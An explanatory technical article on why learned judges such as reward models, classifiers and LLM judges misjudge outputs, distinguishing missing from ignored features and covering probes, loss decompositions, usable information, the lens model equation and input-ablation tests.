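# Diagnosing why reward models and classifiers misjudge outputs: missing features and ignored features

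## Learned judges, features, and the two failures to tell apart

A learned judge is a model trained to score, classify or compare the outputs of another system, usually a language model. Developers train judges because human raters are slow and expensive. The quality label is the verdict a judge should match. It mostly comes from human raters, who often disagree. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, reports that labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Some mismatches between judge and label therefore occur because the label is wrong, and any count of a judge's errors has to allow for them.

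The judge's own errors have two possible causes, which look the same from its scores alone. Either the judge doesn't represent the information needed for the right score, or it does but the score barely depends on that information.

### Three kinds of judge

A classifier assigns a text a probability for each of a fixed set of labels, such as "harmful" and "harmless". Developers use classifiers mainly to filter and flag. In a modern classifier, a transformer (the neural network behind current language models) turns the text into a vector of activations, the representation h. A last layer, the readout, turns h into label probabilities. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) write the readout as softmax(hW), where W has one column of weights per label and softmax converts the resulting scores into probabilities that sum to one.

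A reward model takes in a prompt x and an answer y and puts out a single number:

r(x, y) = w·h(x, y) + b

Here w is a vector of readout weights and b is a constant. The representation usually comes from the final layer at the last token (a token is a word or piece of a word). Recent work still uses this form. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) puts a linear predictor on a 72-billion-parameter language model, and *CRISP* (2026) uses exactly the formula above on two much smaller models. A few readouts are more elaborate, such as the small network with one hidden layer in *OR Else* (2026). Developers mainly use reward models to choose the highest-scoring of several generated answers or to provide the training signal for a language model. In training, the judge's mistakes affect what the language model learns to produce.

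Reward models learn from pairs. A rater sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, assumes that each answer has a hidden strength and that the rater's choice reflects the two strengths with some noise. With the strengths written as e^r, the probability that answer 1 wins is

e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

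Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that this formula gives to the rater's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

The loss is log 2, about 0.693, when the two scores are equal, and it approaches zero as the preferred answer's score rises further above the other's. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so b cancels and the zero of the scale has no meaning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, which makes a reward model closely related to a classifier. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the procedure's strong assumptions: there are no ties, preferences are transitive, an answer's score does not depend on the rival answer, and one number can represent all the ways an answer can be good. Real raters violate these assumptions, which undermines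 some diagnoses more than others.

An LLM judge is a language model with a prompt that tells it how to judge. One well-known prompt, reprinted in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), gives the model a user's question and two answers. It asks for a short comparison that disregards the answers' order and length, followed by a verdict of A, B or C, with C for a tie. Developers use such judges to compare systems, rank models and produce preference data for further training. They can also use a model's verdicts on its own answers to decide which ones a person should check. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) point out the risk that a wrong answer with a high score skips this check and reaches the user.

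An LLM judge's readout is the probability of a verdict word, not the output of a separate reward head. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) scores a solution by the probability of "Yes" when the model is asked whether the solution is correct. Gulati and Wunder normalise the score by dividing the probability of the YES tokens by the combined probability of the YES and NO tokens.

A judge that answers with a verdict word also uses a linear readout, as the reward model does. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) splits a language model into a backbone, which computes h, and an unembedding matrix, which has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary and turns h into a score for each token. If u_A and u_B are the rows for the verdict words, the log-odds of A over B are (u_A − u_B)·h, because the softmax denominators cancel. Here u_A − u_B takes the place of w. But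 Bradley-Terry training fits w to human preferences, while u_A and u_B come from general next-word prediction unless somebody has trained the model to judge.

The same judge model can give different results depending on how its judgement is read from its output probabilities. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared taking the most likely judgement word with averaging all the options, weighted by their probabilities. Averaging was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases.

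Token probabilities are harder to interpret when a judge writes before it decides. In the judge that *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined, the reasoning field came before the verdict field, and the verdict token only copied a commitment already made in the reasoning. The probability of that token is therefore little evidence of how the judge reached its decision. Reading the first token instead can be worse. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found 924 pairs on which small open judges would not have opened with a verdict word. When they forced a choice from the first token on those pairs, swapping the two answers reversed the verdict 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the verdict in the generated text. Accuracy changed by less than a point in seven of their ten test conditions, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would probably not have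 noticed the problem.

### A missing feature and an ignored one

Huo and colleagues illustrate the problem with two answers to a prompt asking what mitochondria do. Answer A says in one sentence that they are the powerhouses of the cell and generate energy through respiration. Answer B is longer and more technical, but it wrongly says that mitochondria translate messenger RNA into the cell's proteins, which is what ribosomes do. The reward model RM-Mistral-7B scored A at 1.23 and B at −0.92. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this gap of 2.15 means about a 90% chance that a rater prefers A.

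The verdict is right, but as Huo and colleagues note, we can't tell from the scores whether the judge relied on correctness, brevity, or both. A judge that only penalized length would also have got this pair right, but it would wrongly mark down accurate long answers.

A different judge ranks B first. A feature is a property of an output, or of an output together with its context, that can vary and may predict quality. The two features that matter in this pair are length and the presence of a factual error. Suppose the representation has one coordinate for each. With invented numbers, answer A has length 1 and error 0, answer B has length 3 and error 1, and the readout weights are 0.5 on length and −0.4 on error. Then A scores 0.5 and B scores 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1, so the judge prefers B even though it is wrong.

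The error is an ignored feature of this judge because it predicts quality and is recoverable from the representation, but the score responds to it too little or not at all. The verdict would reverse if the weight on the error were below −1, or if that weight stayed the same and the weight on length were below 0.2. Whether the score responds too little always depends on the competing features. Here the competing feature is length, which is spurious because it correlates with quality in the training data but doesn't make an answer better.

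If we delete the error coordinate, the error becomes a missing feature. It still predicts quality, but nobody can recover it from the judge's input or representation. A readout could still get this pair right by penalising length. But two answers of equal length, one with the error and one without, have identical representations, so every readout, linear or not, gives them the same score.

The distinction is less clear in real cases, because a representation may encode the error only weakly or partially, and how much of it an investigator recovers depends on the tool.

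### Where the information drops out

The information a judge needs may be missing from its input. Judges have a maximum input length, and text beyond it is cut off before any computation starts. The limit was 512 tokens for prompt and answer together in *OR Else* and 2,048 tokens in *CRISP*. If answer B ran to several pages and the false claim was on the last one, the *OR Else* judge would score a text that didn't contain the error. Some errors also can't be detected from the answer alone, even when it is complete. For example, a judge given a summary without the source document can't check whether the summary misreports it.

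Information about an error may be present in the input but missing from the representation. A small backbone may not have learned to distinguish mitochondria from ribosomes. The architecture can also lose information. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard recipe as discarding the model's outputs at every token but the last. A trace of the error can therefore exist at the words that contain it but not reach the last token, where the readout takes its input. So a claim that a feature is missing has to specify a layer and a position.

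Or it may reach the representation and get too little weight in the readout. The gradient of the loss shows how that can happen. For one pair, with Δ for the score difference, the gradient with respect to w is

−(1 − σ(Δ)) × (h(preferred) − h(rejected))

Each weight changes in proportion to how much its coordinate differs between the two answers. If the training pairs rarely contrast an accurate answer with an inaccurate one, the weight on inaccuracy stays near its initial value. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) similarly concludes that when a robot learns a reward from human demonstrations that carry no information about a feature, any weight on that feature fits the demonstrations equally well.

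The factor in front matters too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) observes that this factor shrinks as the model grows confident. At a score difference of 3, it is about 0.05. If length alone already separates most pairs by a wide margin, little gradient remains for the readout to learn about errors. This last step is an inference from the formula, and it is less certain under full fine-tuning, where h changes along with w.

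### Decodable, causally effective, used

Much of the argument over what a judge "knows" comes from running three claims together. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, separate them for the human preference label, and the same division works for any feature:

1. The feature is decodable. An investigator can predict it from the judge's activations, usually with a probe, a small model trained on those activations while the judge itself stays frozen.
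2. The feature is causally effective. Changing it inside the judge changes the verdict.
3. The judge used the feature in reaching this particular verdict.

A probe can decode a feature from a model's activations even when the model doesn't use those activations to produce its answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. Probes could read the count from certain final-layer activations with high accuracy, yet swapping those activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, swaps flipped the answer at positions where probes recovered little about the count. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found a related split within single probes on language models. Removing the features that a probe shared with the model flipped the output far more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on.

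Decodability is easy to overstate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a probe may detect something that merely accompanies the feature. A flexible enough probe can also score well by exploiting noise. Gulati and Wunder trained their probe on whether answers were correct, but they caution that correctness usually coincides with the judge's own assessment, so the probe may be detecting that assessment instead.

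The second claim also doesn't imply the third. In the invented example, raising answer B's error coordinate from 1 to 4, a value that no real answer produces, lowers B's score to −0.1 and flips the verdict. But in the actual comparison, the error lowered the score by only 0.4, and length decided the verdict. Interventions on real models have a further problem, because the investigator has no clean coordinate to change. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) reviews evidence that these interventions can leave part of the target feature in place, or can damage correlated features and get most of their effect from that damage.

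Mukherjee and Sitaram claim to establish the first two for preference information in their judges, and they leave the third open. They also report that, across 39 judges, there was almost no correlation between how early an edit could flip the verdict and how much a probe improved on the verdict (a rank correlation of 0.06). One would expect this if decodability and causal effect are separate properties.

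A feature is ignored when the first claim holds but the second fails, or holds too weakly over the range found in real answers. A feature is missing when the first claim fails. The third claim matters for explaining a single verdict but often isn't needed for a repair.

The repair depends on which failure occurred. If the error never reached the input, the judge needs a longer context window or the source document. If it reached the input but not the representation, the backbone has to change, through new training data or a larger model. *OR Else* froze its backbone and trained only the readout, and no amount of preference data can add a missing feature that way. An ignored feature needs only a new readout, which takes far less compute to train. The smallest readout that Mukherjee and Sitaram fitted to a 24-billion-parameter judge had 41 parameters, whereas retraining the judge updated all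 23.6 billion.

Someone who mistakes an ignored feature for a missing one may waste computing on a larger model that goes wrong in the same way. If the larger model is trained on the same comparisons, and errors never vary in them, the comparisons don't determine how much weight errors get, whatever the model's size.

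## Estimating how much of the error comes from each source

Before choosing a repair, a developer needs to know how much of the judge's error comes from each cause. The most direct way to find out is to classify the errors one at a time. This works in small cases but not for large judges, where the developer has to divide the average error between the causes instead.

### Classifying a single error

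Meek (2016), in *A Characterization of Prediction Errors*, proves that four types cover every error a trained classifier can make. The setting has a target function that gives each object its right label, a training set of labelled objects, a set of features, and a learning algorithm that sees objects only through those features. For a judge with a frozen backbone, the representation h supplies the features, and the algorithm is whatever trains the readout. The types and their tests are:

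1. A mislabelling error comes from a training label that differs from the target. A person has to check the label.
2. A representation error occurs when no classifier within the algorithm's reach gets the whole training set right.
3. A learner error occurs when such a classifier exists but the algorithm returned a different one.
4. A boundary error concerns an object outside the training set. The test is to add the object with its correct label and retrain. If the new classifier gets the whole enlarged set right, it was a boundary error.

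The proof first considers an error on a training object. If the training set contains a wrong label, the error counts as mislabelling. When all the labels are right, the error is a learner error if some reachable classifier fits them all and a representation error if none does. For an error on a new object, the proof assumes there are no errors on the training set, then considers retraining with the object added. The retrained classifier either fits the enlarged set or makes an error on it, in which case the first argument applies again.

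A missing feature corresponds to what Meek calls feature blindness, where the algorithm has no feature that tells two objects apart. For example, two answers might differ only in a false claim about mitochondria and have the same h. But representation errors also include cases where the family of classifiers is too weak. A linear classifier can't learn exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, even though it has both inputs. A linear readout would have the same problem if length helped answers to open questions and hurt answers to factual ones. In that case h already contains the needed features, so a richer readout would be enough to fix the error.

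An ignored feature shows up as either a learner error or a boundary error. A learner error is an optimisation error if a correct classifier has a lower loss than the one the algorithm returned, which means training failed to minimise the loss. It is an objective error if every correct classifier has a higher loss, usually because of regularisation (a penalty on large weights). Retraining with a weaker penalty can reveal an objective error. A boundary error is likely if no training pair contrasted an accurate answer with an inaccurate one, because adding one such pair can then change the model's weight on inaccuracy.

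This scheme is a poor way to count a large judge's errors, because the proof stops at the first wrong label, even if that label is unrelated to the error. Human preference data nearly always contain some wrong labels, so applying the scheme literally would attribute every training-set error of a reward model to mislabelling.

The readout's capacity can also make the test above misleading. A linear readout on a representation of 4,096 numbers can fit any labels on 4,096 pairs, as long as the differences between the paired representations are linearly independent. If a developer adds a misjudged pair to a training set of fewer than 4,096 pairs and retrains without a penalty, the readout will almost always judge that pair correctly. The test would count this as a boundary error, but the readout may have memorised the label. To distinguish a learned feature from a memorised label, the developer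 needs to test the readout on pairs it didn't train on.

### When the label may be wrong

No algorithm can separate mislabelling errors from representation errors in general. Meek shows this with two objects, one labelled 1 and the other 0, and a learner with no feature that distinguishes them, so it must get one of them wrong. The second label may be a mistake, in which case the target gives both objects a 1. Or both labels may be correct, and the learner lacks a feature that would separate the objects, such as one with the value 5 for one object and 7 for the other. The training data are identical in both cases, so a person has to examine the objects to tell which kind of error occurred.

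A published failure of DeepSeek-GRM-27B, a reward model that writes out criteria and a critique before it scores, has this ambiguity. A user complained that the cryptocurrency prices in an earlier answer were wrong. One new answer admitted to having no live data and explained where to find prices. The other gave a table of supposedly updated prices. The reward model ranked the first answer higher, but the benchmark labeled the second as better. DeepSeek's researchers attributed the failure to the reward model's inability to check live data and to badly balanced weights. But if the second answer was also written without live data, its prices were invented and the reward model's ranking was right.

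Meek proposes reducing the work of inspection by looking for an invalidation set, which is a set of labelled examples, as small as possible, that the learner can't fit. For a linear learner with d features, this set has at most d + 2 examples, which could be far too many to read when d is 4,096. For a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training object, the set has at most two. A similar routine could be practical for judges, with raters relabelling comparisons whose representations are nearly identical but whose labels differ.

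Repeated labels also show how much of the average error no judge could avoid. Suppose a share p of raters would prefer answer A in a given pair. The best possible judge picks the majority's answer and matches a single rater's label with probability max(p, 1 − p). Two raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If we know only the average agreement a between two raters, the ceiling on a judge's accuracy lies between

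a and (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

The InstructGPT labellers' agreement rate a was 72.6%, which puts the ceiling between 72.6% and 83.6%. It is 83.6% if raters disagree equally often on every pair, and 72.6% if they are unanimous on about 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. A judge that matches such labels 70% of the time might therefore have anywhere from 2.6 to 13.6 points left to gain. Collecting three or more labels per pair would narrow this range by showing whether the disagreement is spread out or concentrated in a few pairs.

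Raters can still agree on wrong labels. If they all like long answers, a judge can reach the ceiling by rewarding length.

### Splitting the average loss

Let y be the quality label, x the input the judge received, and m the material withheld from it, such as the source document of a summary. The conditional entropy H(y|x) is the lowest average log loss that any predictor could reach from x, with unlimited computation. Let V be a family of permitted readouts, for example all linear ones, and let H_V(y|h) be the lowest average log loss that a member of V can reach from h. Then the judge's average log loss is

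loss = H(y|x,m) + [H(y|x) − H(y|x,m)] + [H(y|h) − H(y|x)] + [H_V(y|h) − H(y|h)] + [loss − H_V(y|h)]

Everything on the right cancels except the loss, so the identity holds by arithmetic. It is useful because the parts call for different repairs. In the order of the formula, they are:

| Part of the loss | Where it comes from | What an investigator can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise | Raters disagree even with all the material in front of them | A range, from repeated labels |
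| Withheld material | The judge never received something that predicts the label | A rough figure, from predictors trained with and without the material |
| Encoding loss | The representation lacks something that was in the input | A rough figure, usually merged with the form gap |
| Form gap | The representation holds the information in a form that the permitted readouts can't use | A minimum, from a richer readout, if the simpler one was fitted well |
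| Readout shortfall | Some permitted readout does better than the judge's own | A minimum, from a refitted readout |

Missing features add to withheld material or encoding loss, and ignored features add to the readout shortfall. None of the first four parts can be negative. Extra material can't raise the entropy, and h can't contain more information about y than the x it comes from. The readout shortfall can't be negative either if the judge's own readout belongs to V. But an LLM judge that reasons in writing before its verdict does more computation than a linear readout of one vector, so its loss could fall below H_V(y|h).

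The quantity H_V comes from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Their motivating case is an intercepted, encrypted message. In Shannon's information theory it carries a lot of information about the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computation could decrypt it. To a reader without that computation it is worthless. They therefore define the V-information from X to Y as

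I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

where H_V(Y) is the best loss a member of V can reach without seeing X. With evenly balanced labels this is 0.693, so a linear readout that reaches a loss of 0.5 has found 0.193 of usable information. Enlarging V can lower H_V(y|h) or leave it unchanged but can't raise it, which is why the form gap is never negative. If V contains every possible function, H_V is the ordinary entropy and the form gap is zero.

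Unlike Shannon information, usable information can grow through computation. For example, decrypting a message makes it more usable. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that features of a text are often more usable than the raw text, much as embeddings are easier to learn from than short word sequences. So a developer can't estimate the encoding loss by fitting the same simple model to x and to h, because the model may do better on h even though h has lost information. This method can also overestimate the loss. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation can hold a lot of total information about a label but little usable information if the encoding is highly nonlinear.

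The encoding loss in Shannon's sense may be close to zero for many judges, because a vector of thousands of real numbers can give almost every text its own point, and an unlimited decoder could recover the text from that point. In practice, a developer can only test whether a decoder of reasonable size recovers a feature, so a claim that a feature is missing from h is always relative to some V.

Estimation is the main reason to prefer H_V. Xu and colleagues review estimators of Shannon information and find them unreliable in high dimensions. The estimates of one can't exceed the logarithm of the batch size, and the variance of another grows at least exponentially with the true value. For V-information they prove a bound on the error. If log-probabilities stay within ±B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ the estimate from N examples is off by at most

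4R + 2B√(2 log(1/δ) / N)

where R measures how easily the family V fits random noise. The guarantee is weak at the sample sizes in this section. With B = 3, 95% confidence and 1,000 pairs, the second part alone is 0.52, when guessing costs only 0.693. It takes 100,000 pairs to bring it down to 0.05. Measuring the loss of a fitted readout on held-out pairs usually gives a much tighter answer, although only for that readout.

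*Beyond calibration* (2022) uses an established statistical method from Kull and Flach to split the same loss into calibration loss, grouping loss and irreducible loss. Calibration loss arises when scores differ from the observed frequencies, for example when answers scored 0.8 turn out to be good 60% of the time. Grouping loss arises when answers with the same score have different true probabilities of being good. The rest is irreducible. Suppose half the answers are good with probability 0.9, the other half with probability 0.1, and the judge scores them all 0.5. The judge is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for telling good answers from bad ones. Its loss is 0.693, of which 0.325 is irreducible and 0.368 is grouping loss.

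*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) interprets the grouping loss as information lost between the input and the score. This includes both information h never encoded and information the readout discarded, so a large grouping loss doesn't distinguish missing features from ignored ones. Splitting the loss into what is lost from the input to h and what is lost from h to the score separates the two.

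Calibration also affects the readout shortfall. Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by ten doesn't change its verdicts, but it raises the log loss on a wrongly ordered pair with a score gap of 0.5 from 0.97 to 5.01. Someone who only cares about verdicts should first fit a single scaling factor to the scores, or use accuracy instead of log loss.

### A worked split

We can divide accuracy in the same way. In an invented example with 1,000 held-out pairs, the label ceiling is 95%, estimated from repeated labels by raters who had all the material. The best predictor anyone has trained on the judge's own input reaches 91%. A readout refitted on the frozen h, using other pairs, reaches 82%. The judge itself reaches 70%.

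Of the 30 points of error, 5 come from label noise, 4 from withheld material, and 12 from the readout shortfall. The other 9, which lie between the judge's input and the refitted readout, combine the encoding loss and the form gap.

These are net figures. A reduction of 120 errors per 1,000 pairs could come from the refitted readout correcting 160 of the judge's errors and misjudging 40 pairs that the judge had right. The split therefore doesn't assign each of the 300 errors to a cause.

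The 12 points are a lower bound on the readout shortfall, because a better search or more training pairs might find a readout of h that scores above 82%. Sampling error could still put the true figure below 12. With 160 corrections and 40 new mistakes, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 9 to 15. The bound also assumes that the developer didn't choose the readout by its score on these same pairs, since the best score among many candidates is partly luck.

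The 4 and the 9 can be too high or too low because each is a difference between two uncertain numbers. If a better predictor could reach 93% from the judge's input, withheld material would account for 2 points instead of 4, and the next part for 11 instead of 9. If the true label ceiling were 97%, withheld material would account for 6 points. If a better linear readout reached 86%, the 9 would shrink to 5 and the shortfall would grow to 16.

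If instead a small neural network on h reached 86% and no linear readout could exceed 82%, at least 4 of the 9 points would come from the form gap. The other 5 could come from encoding loss or from information that h holds in a still more complicated form.

In this example, I_V and related measures would support starting with the readout, which is the largest and best-established source of error and the easiest to repair. But the refit doesn't show which feature the old readout ignored, and some of its accuracy gain may come from relying more on length or another spurious feature.

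### Testing one candidate feature

A developer who suspects a particular feature can regress the judge's error on it. For each pair, let y be 1 if the rater preferred answer 1 and 0 otherwise. The error is the residual y − σ(Δ), the label minus the probability implied by the judge's scores. The regressor is the difference in the feature's value between the two answers.

Suppose that in 200 of the pairs, exactly one answer contains a factual error. Raters chose the accurate answer 80% of the time, and the judge gave it an average probability of 55%. The average residual in favour of accuracy is 0.25, with a standard error of about 0.03, so the judge clearly gives factual errors too little weight. The average residual in favour of length might be negative, which would mean the judge favours longer answers more than raters do.

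This finding doesn't show whether the readout ignores the factual error or h is missing it. At the minimum of the Bradley-Terry loss, the residuals times the differences in h add up to zero for every coordinate of h, and so for every weighted sum of coordinates. If the factual error is such a weighted sum, a large slope means that the readout isn't at the minimum for these pairs. Training may have stopped early, a penalty may have held the weight down, or the training pairs may have been different. If h doesn't contain the error at all, the minimum doesn't constrain the slope, and a perfectly fitted readout would produce the same 0.25.

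Some positive results are false alarms. If a judge is overconfident, its residuals correlate with its own score, and therefore with any feature the score uses. The remedy is to predict the label from the score difference and the candidate feature together, and check whether the feature still helps. This added benefit is conditional usable information, which *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* describes as the information about a label that is usable beyond another variable, in this case the judge's score. *Data Checklist* uses it to control for chosen attributes. Correlated features are still a problem, because if inaccurate answers also tend to be badly organised, the slope could reflect either property. And if raters overlook the inaccuracies, the labels won't reflect them and the test can't detect them.

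A pointwise version of usable information helps in choosing which pairs to read. It compares the probability that a fitted predictor gives to the actual label with and without the input. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the pointwise value, unlike the average, can be negative, which happens when the predictor would have done better by ignoring the input. The judge most needed the feature on pairs with high values. The labels of pairs with strongly negative values are worth rechecking.

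### The lens model equation

Psychologists who study human judgement have a method that handles many features at once. It rests on Egon Brunswik's lens model, in which a person infers something unobservable from cues. The example in Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026), in *Brunswik’s fundamental principle explained*, is a tourist who estimates the height of a skyscraper from its number of floors and the heights of nearby buildings. The investigator lists the cues and fits two linear regressions on them, one to the truth and one to the person's judgements. The lens model equation then breaks down the correlation r between judgement and truth:

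r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

Re is the multiple correlation between the cues and the truth, and Rs is the multiple correlation between the cues and the judgements. G is the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions. It equals 1 when the cues have the same relative weights in both. C is the correlation between the residuals of the two regressions.

With Re = 0.8, Rs = 0.9, G = 0.6 and C = 0, the judge's scores correlate with the truth at only 0.43. Correcting the weights (G = 1) raises the correlation to 0.72. Making the scores perfectly predictable from the cues (Rs = 1) without correcting the weights would raise it only to 0.48, so most of the error in this case comes from misweighting.

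*The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses' risk assessment judgements* used the equation this way. Nurses assessed risk less accurately with simulated patients than with written cases, and the study attributes the drop to a lower G. The nurses applied their knowledge as consistently as they did with written cases, but their use of vital signs matched the signs' real relation to the outcome less closely.

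Psychologists often interpret a low Rs in people as inconsistency. A reward model gives the same input the same score every time, so a low Rs means that its score depends on something outside the list, or depends on the listed cues in a nonlinear way. C measures how much of this dependence the judge shares with the truth. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) cites an average C of 0.08 and leaves the term out of its analysis. In the example above, a C of that size would add 0.02 to the correlation. We have less reason to expect a small C from a neural network, which may respond to many unlisted features. The meta-analysis also found that correcting for measurement error and similar artefacts raised the estimated components, so noisy labels or cue annotations can make a judge look worse than it is.

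*Represented but misread* (2026) applies the equation to language models' answers and to the scores of probes on their representations. If G is high for the probe and low for the answers, the model encodes the cues but doesn't use them properly. In one analysis, after post-training (the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant), most models weighted cues against their validity in their answers. G was −0.58 for Gemma 3 12B and −0.61 for Qwen3. The base version of Qwen3 was already at −0.53, so post-training can't have caused most of its misweighting.

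In another analysis, post-training lowered G from 0.83 to 0.26 in Gemma 3 4B and raised it from 0.17 to 0.53 in Qwen3. Afterwards, all the models treated long, detailed reviews as truthful, although length and detail had almost no correlation with the truth (0.03). They ignored first-person pronouns, the most valid single cue, which had a correlation with the truth of −0.33. This shows that the answers underuse the cue, but the probe is needed to determine whether the models encode it.

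The true side of the lens isn't needed to study only how a judge weights cues. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) uses the linear model to compare how organisations and language models weight the same cues. *JudgeProfile* (2026) fits a regularised logistic regression for each of 19 LLM judges, predicting the judge's own overall verdicts from 87 attribute directions. It separates which attributes a judge can distinguish from how much weight the judge gives them.

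Fitted weights can differ between judges even when the true weights don't, and *JudgeProfile* includes a control for this. It assigns all 19 judges the same weights, generates verdicts from what each judge perceives, and refits the regressions 20 times. The agreement between these refitted weights shows the most agreement the method could find.

Each of these regressions uses one set of weights for every case. Scholten and colleagues quote Karelaia and Hogarth's objection that people use different cues on different trials, which a single regression can't capture. A judge may likewise give correctness more weight in mathematics than in poetry. Fitting a separate regression for each type of prompt helps, but leaves fewer pairs for each one.

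### Counting errors by hand

Some researchers read the failures instead of using statistics. *CUARewardBench* (2025) is a benchmark for judges of computer-using agents, which are systems that operate ordinary software through the screen. The judge sees a task and a series of screenshots and decides whether the agent succeeded. The researchers sorted 53 failures of GLM-4.5V-106B, the best of the seven models they tested, into five categories.

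| Category | Failures | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 19 | 35.8% | The judge noted that a decimal separator was set correctly, then reversed its conclusion |
| Visual understanding | 16 | 30.2% | It missed that the last few characters of a line had no strike-through |
| Action understanding | 9 | 17.0% | It failed to infer from the screenshots that the agent had clicked "OK" |
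| Knowledge | 8 | 15.1% | It didn't know that Ubuntu has separate settings for text size and screen magnification |
| Inherent limits | 1 | 1.9% | No screenshot showed the size of a compressed image file |

The inherent-limit errors clearly come from material the judge wasn't given. The knowledge errors look like missing features, and the reasoning errors come closest to ignored ones, because the judge had already written down the right finding. The other two categories are harder to place. Marking click positions on the screenshots greatly reduces action errors, so part of that category is a problem with the input. In the strike-through case, the missing formatting was in the image, but the judge's output doesn't show whether its representation encoded it. The written reasoning may also differ from how the judge reached its verdict.

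Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for the share of reasoning errors runs from about 23% to 49%, which is too wide to rank them above visual errors with any confidence. The mix of errors also depends on the prompt. The judge's 53 errors came from a strict prompt that asks about redundant steps and the first mistake as well as overall success. Based on the published rates for 272 runs, the judge wrongly rejected about 32 successful runs and wrongly accepted about 22 failed runs with that prompt. With a more lenient prompt, it wrongly rejected about 10 successful runs and wrongly accepted about 39 failed ones. The total changed little, from 54 to 49, but a developer who hand-coded the errors under the lenient prompt would have read a largely different set.

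DeepSeek's researchers did a similar analysis of DeepSeek-GRM-27B, with ten random errors from each benchmark. They attributed most of the difficulty to answers that were too complex or specialised for the judge, including tasks that involve counting or matching patterns, and to a lack of expert knowledge. The criteria the judge wrote were mostly right, but the weights it gave them sometimes led to the wrong score. Unlike the scheme in *CUARewardBench*, theirs has a category for labels that the annotator disagreed with, so a wrong label doesn't have to count as a failure of the judge. A few of the errors fell into this category.

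## Testing whether the judge was shown what it needed

One of the 53 failures in *CUARewardBench* was unavoidable because no screenshot showed the file size the judge had to check. A developer can look for such failures by changing what the judge receives and counting its errors again, without reading the failures one by one or having access to the judge's activations.

### The same judge with and without the material

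The developer picks one piece of input, such as the source document, the instruction, a reference answer or a log of the tools an agent called. The judge then scores the same items with and without that piece, while the model, the rest of the prompt and the scoring rule stay the same. Only the items on which the two runs disagree are evidence of whether the piece helps. If adding it corrects 60 of 500 verdicts and makes 20 correct ones wrong, accuracy rises by 8 percentage points. McNemar's test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 60 to 20 if changes in either direction were equally likely, which here is well under 0.001.

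Adding the source to a judge's input and removing it both compare how well the judge does with and without the source, but the meaning of the result depends on which version the developer uses. If the deployed judge lacks the source and does better with it, its input was missing a feature that predicts quality. If the deployed judge receives the source and does no worse without it, the judge was ignoring it, provided the source could have helped. Showing that it could have helped requires separate evidence, such as raters or another judge doing better with the source on the same items.

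When adding material to the judge's input improves its judgments, the gain points to missing input only if the material differs from item to item. A rubric that is the same for every item can't carry information about which items are good, so if it helps, the judge already had the information and was using it badly. Wording alone can have a large effect. In *What Do Audio-Language Judges of Generated Music Listen For?*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) asked five models to rate 2,748 music clips. The correlation between one model's quality ratings and the experts' ranged from 0.00 to 0.25 across three wordings of the same instruction.

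### Why no change inside the judge restores a missing distinction

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, give an example from a set of answers written from retrieved passages. The question was how much people typically pay to build another storey onto a home. The answering system replied that it couldn't work this out from the three passages it had retrieved, although one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the same judge also received the passages, it flagged the answer and cited the price range.

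If the passages had not given a price, the same answer would have been correct. A judge shown only the answer gets the same text in both cases. If it accepts that text with probability p, it is wrong with probability p when the passages give a price and 1 − p when they don't. When the two cases are equally common, its error rate is 50% for any p.

The data-processing inequality states this in general. Let x be the judge's input, y the quality label and v the verdict. If the judge computes v from x, with no other access to y, then

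I(y; v) ≤ I(y; x)

where I(y; x) = H(y) − H(y|x) is the information that x carries about y. A larger backbone or a better readout can bring the left side closer to the right, but neither can raise the right side. In the log-loss identity, this limit is the part due to withheld material.

World knowledge is a second source of information for the judge, because its weights hold facts from training as well as the rules for processing x. These facts help when the label depends on something generally true, such as what mitochondria do, but much less when it depends on a particular document. A judge may have learned typical building costs, but it can't infer from them whether these three passages mention any. Retraining could let it distinguish passages that do from passages that don't only by putting the passages into its weights, which is another way of supplying them.

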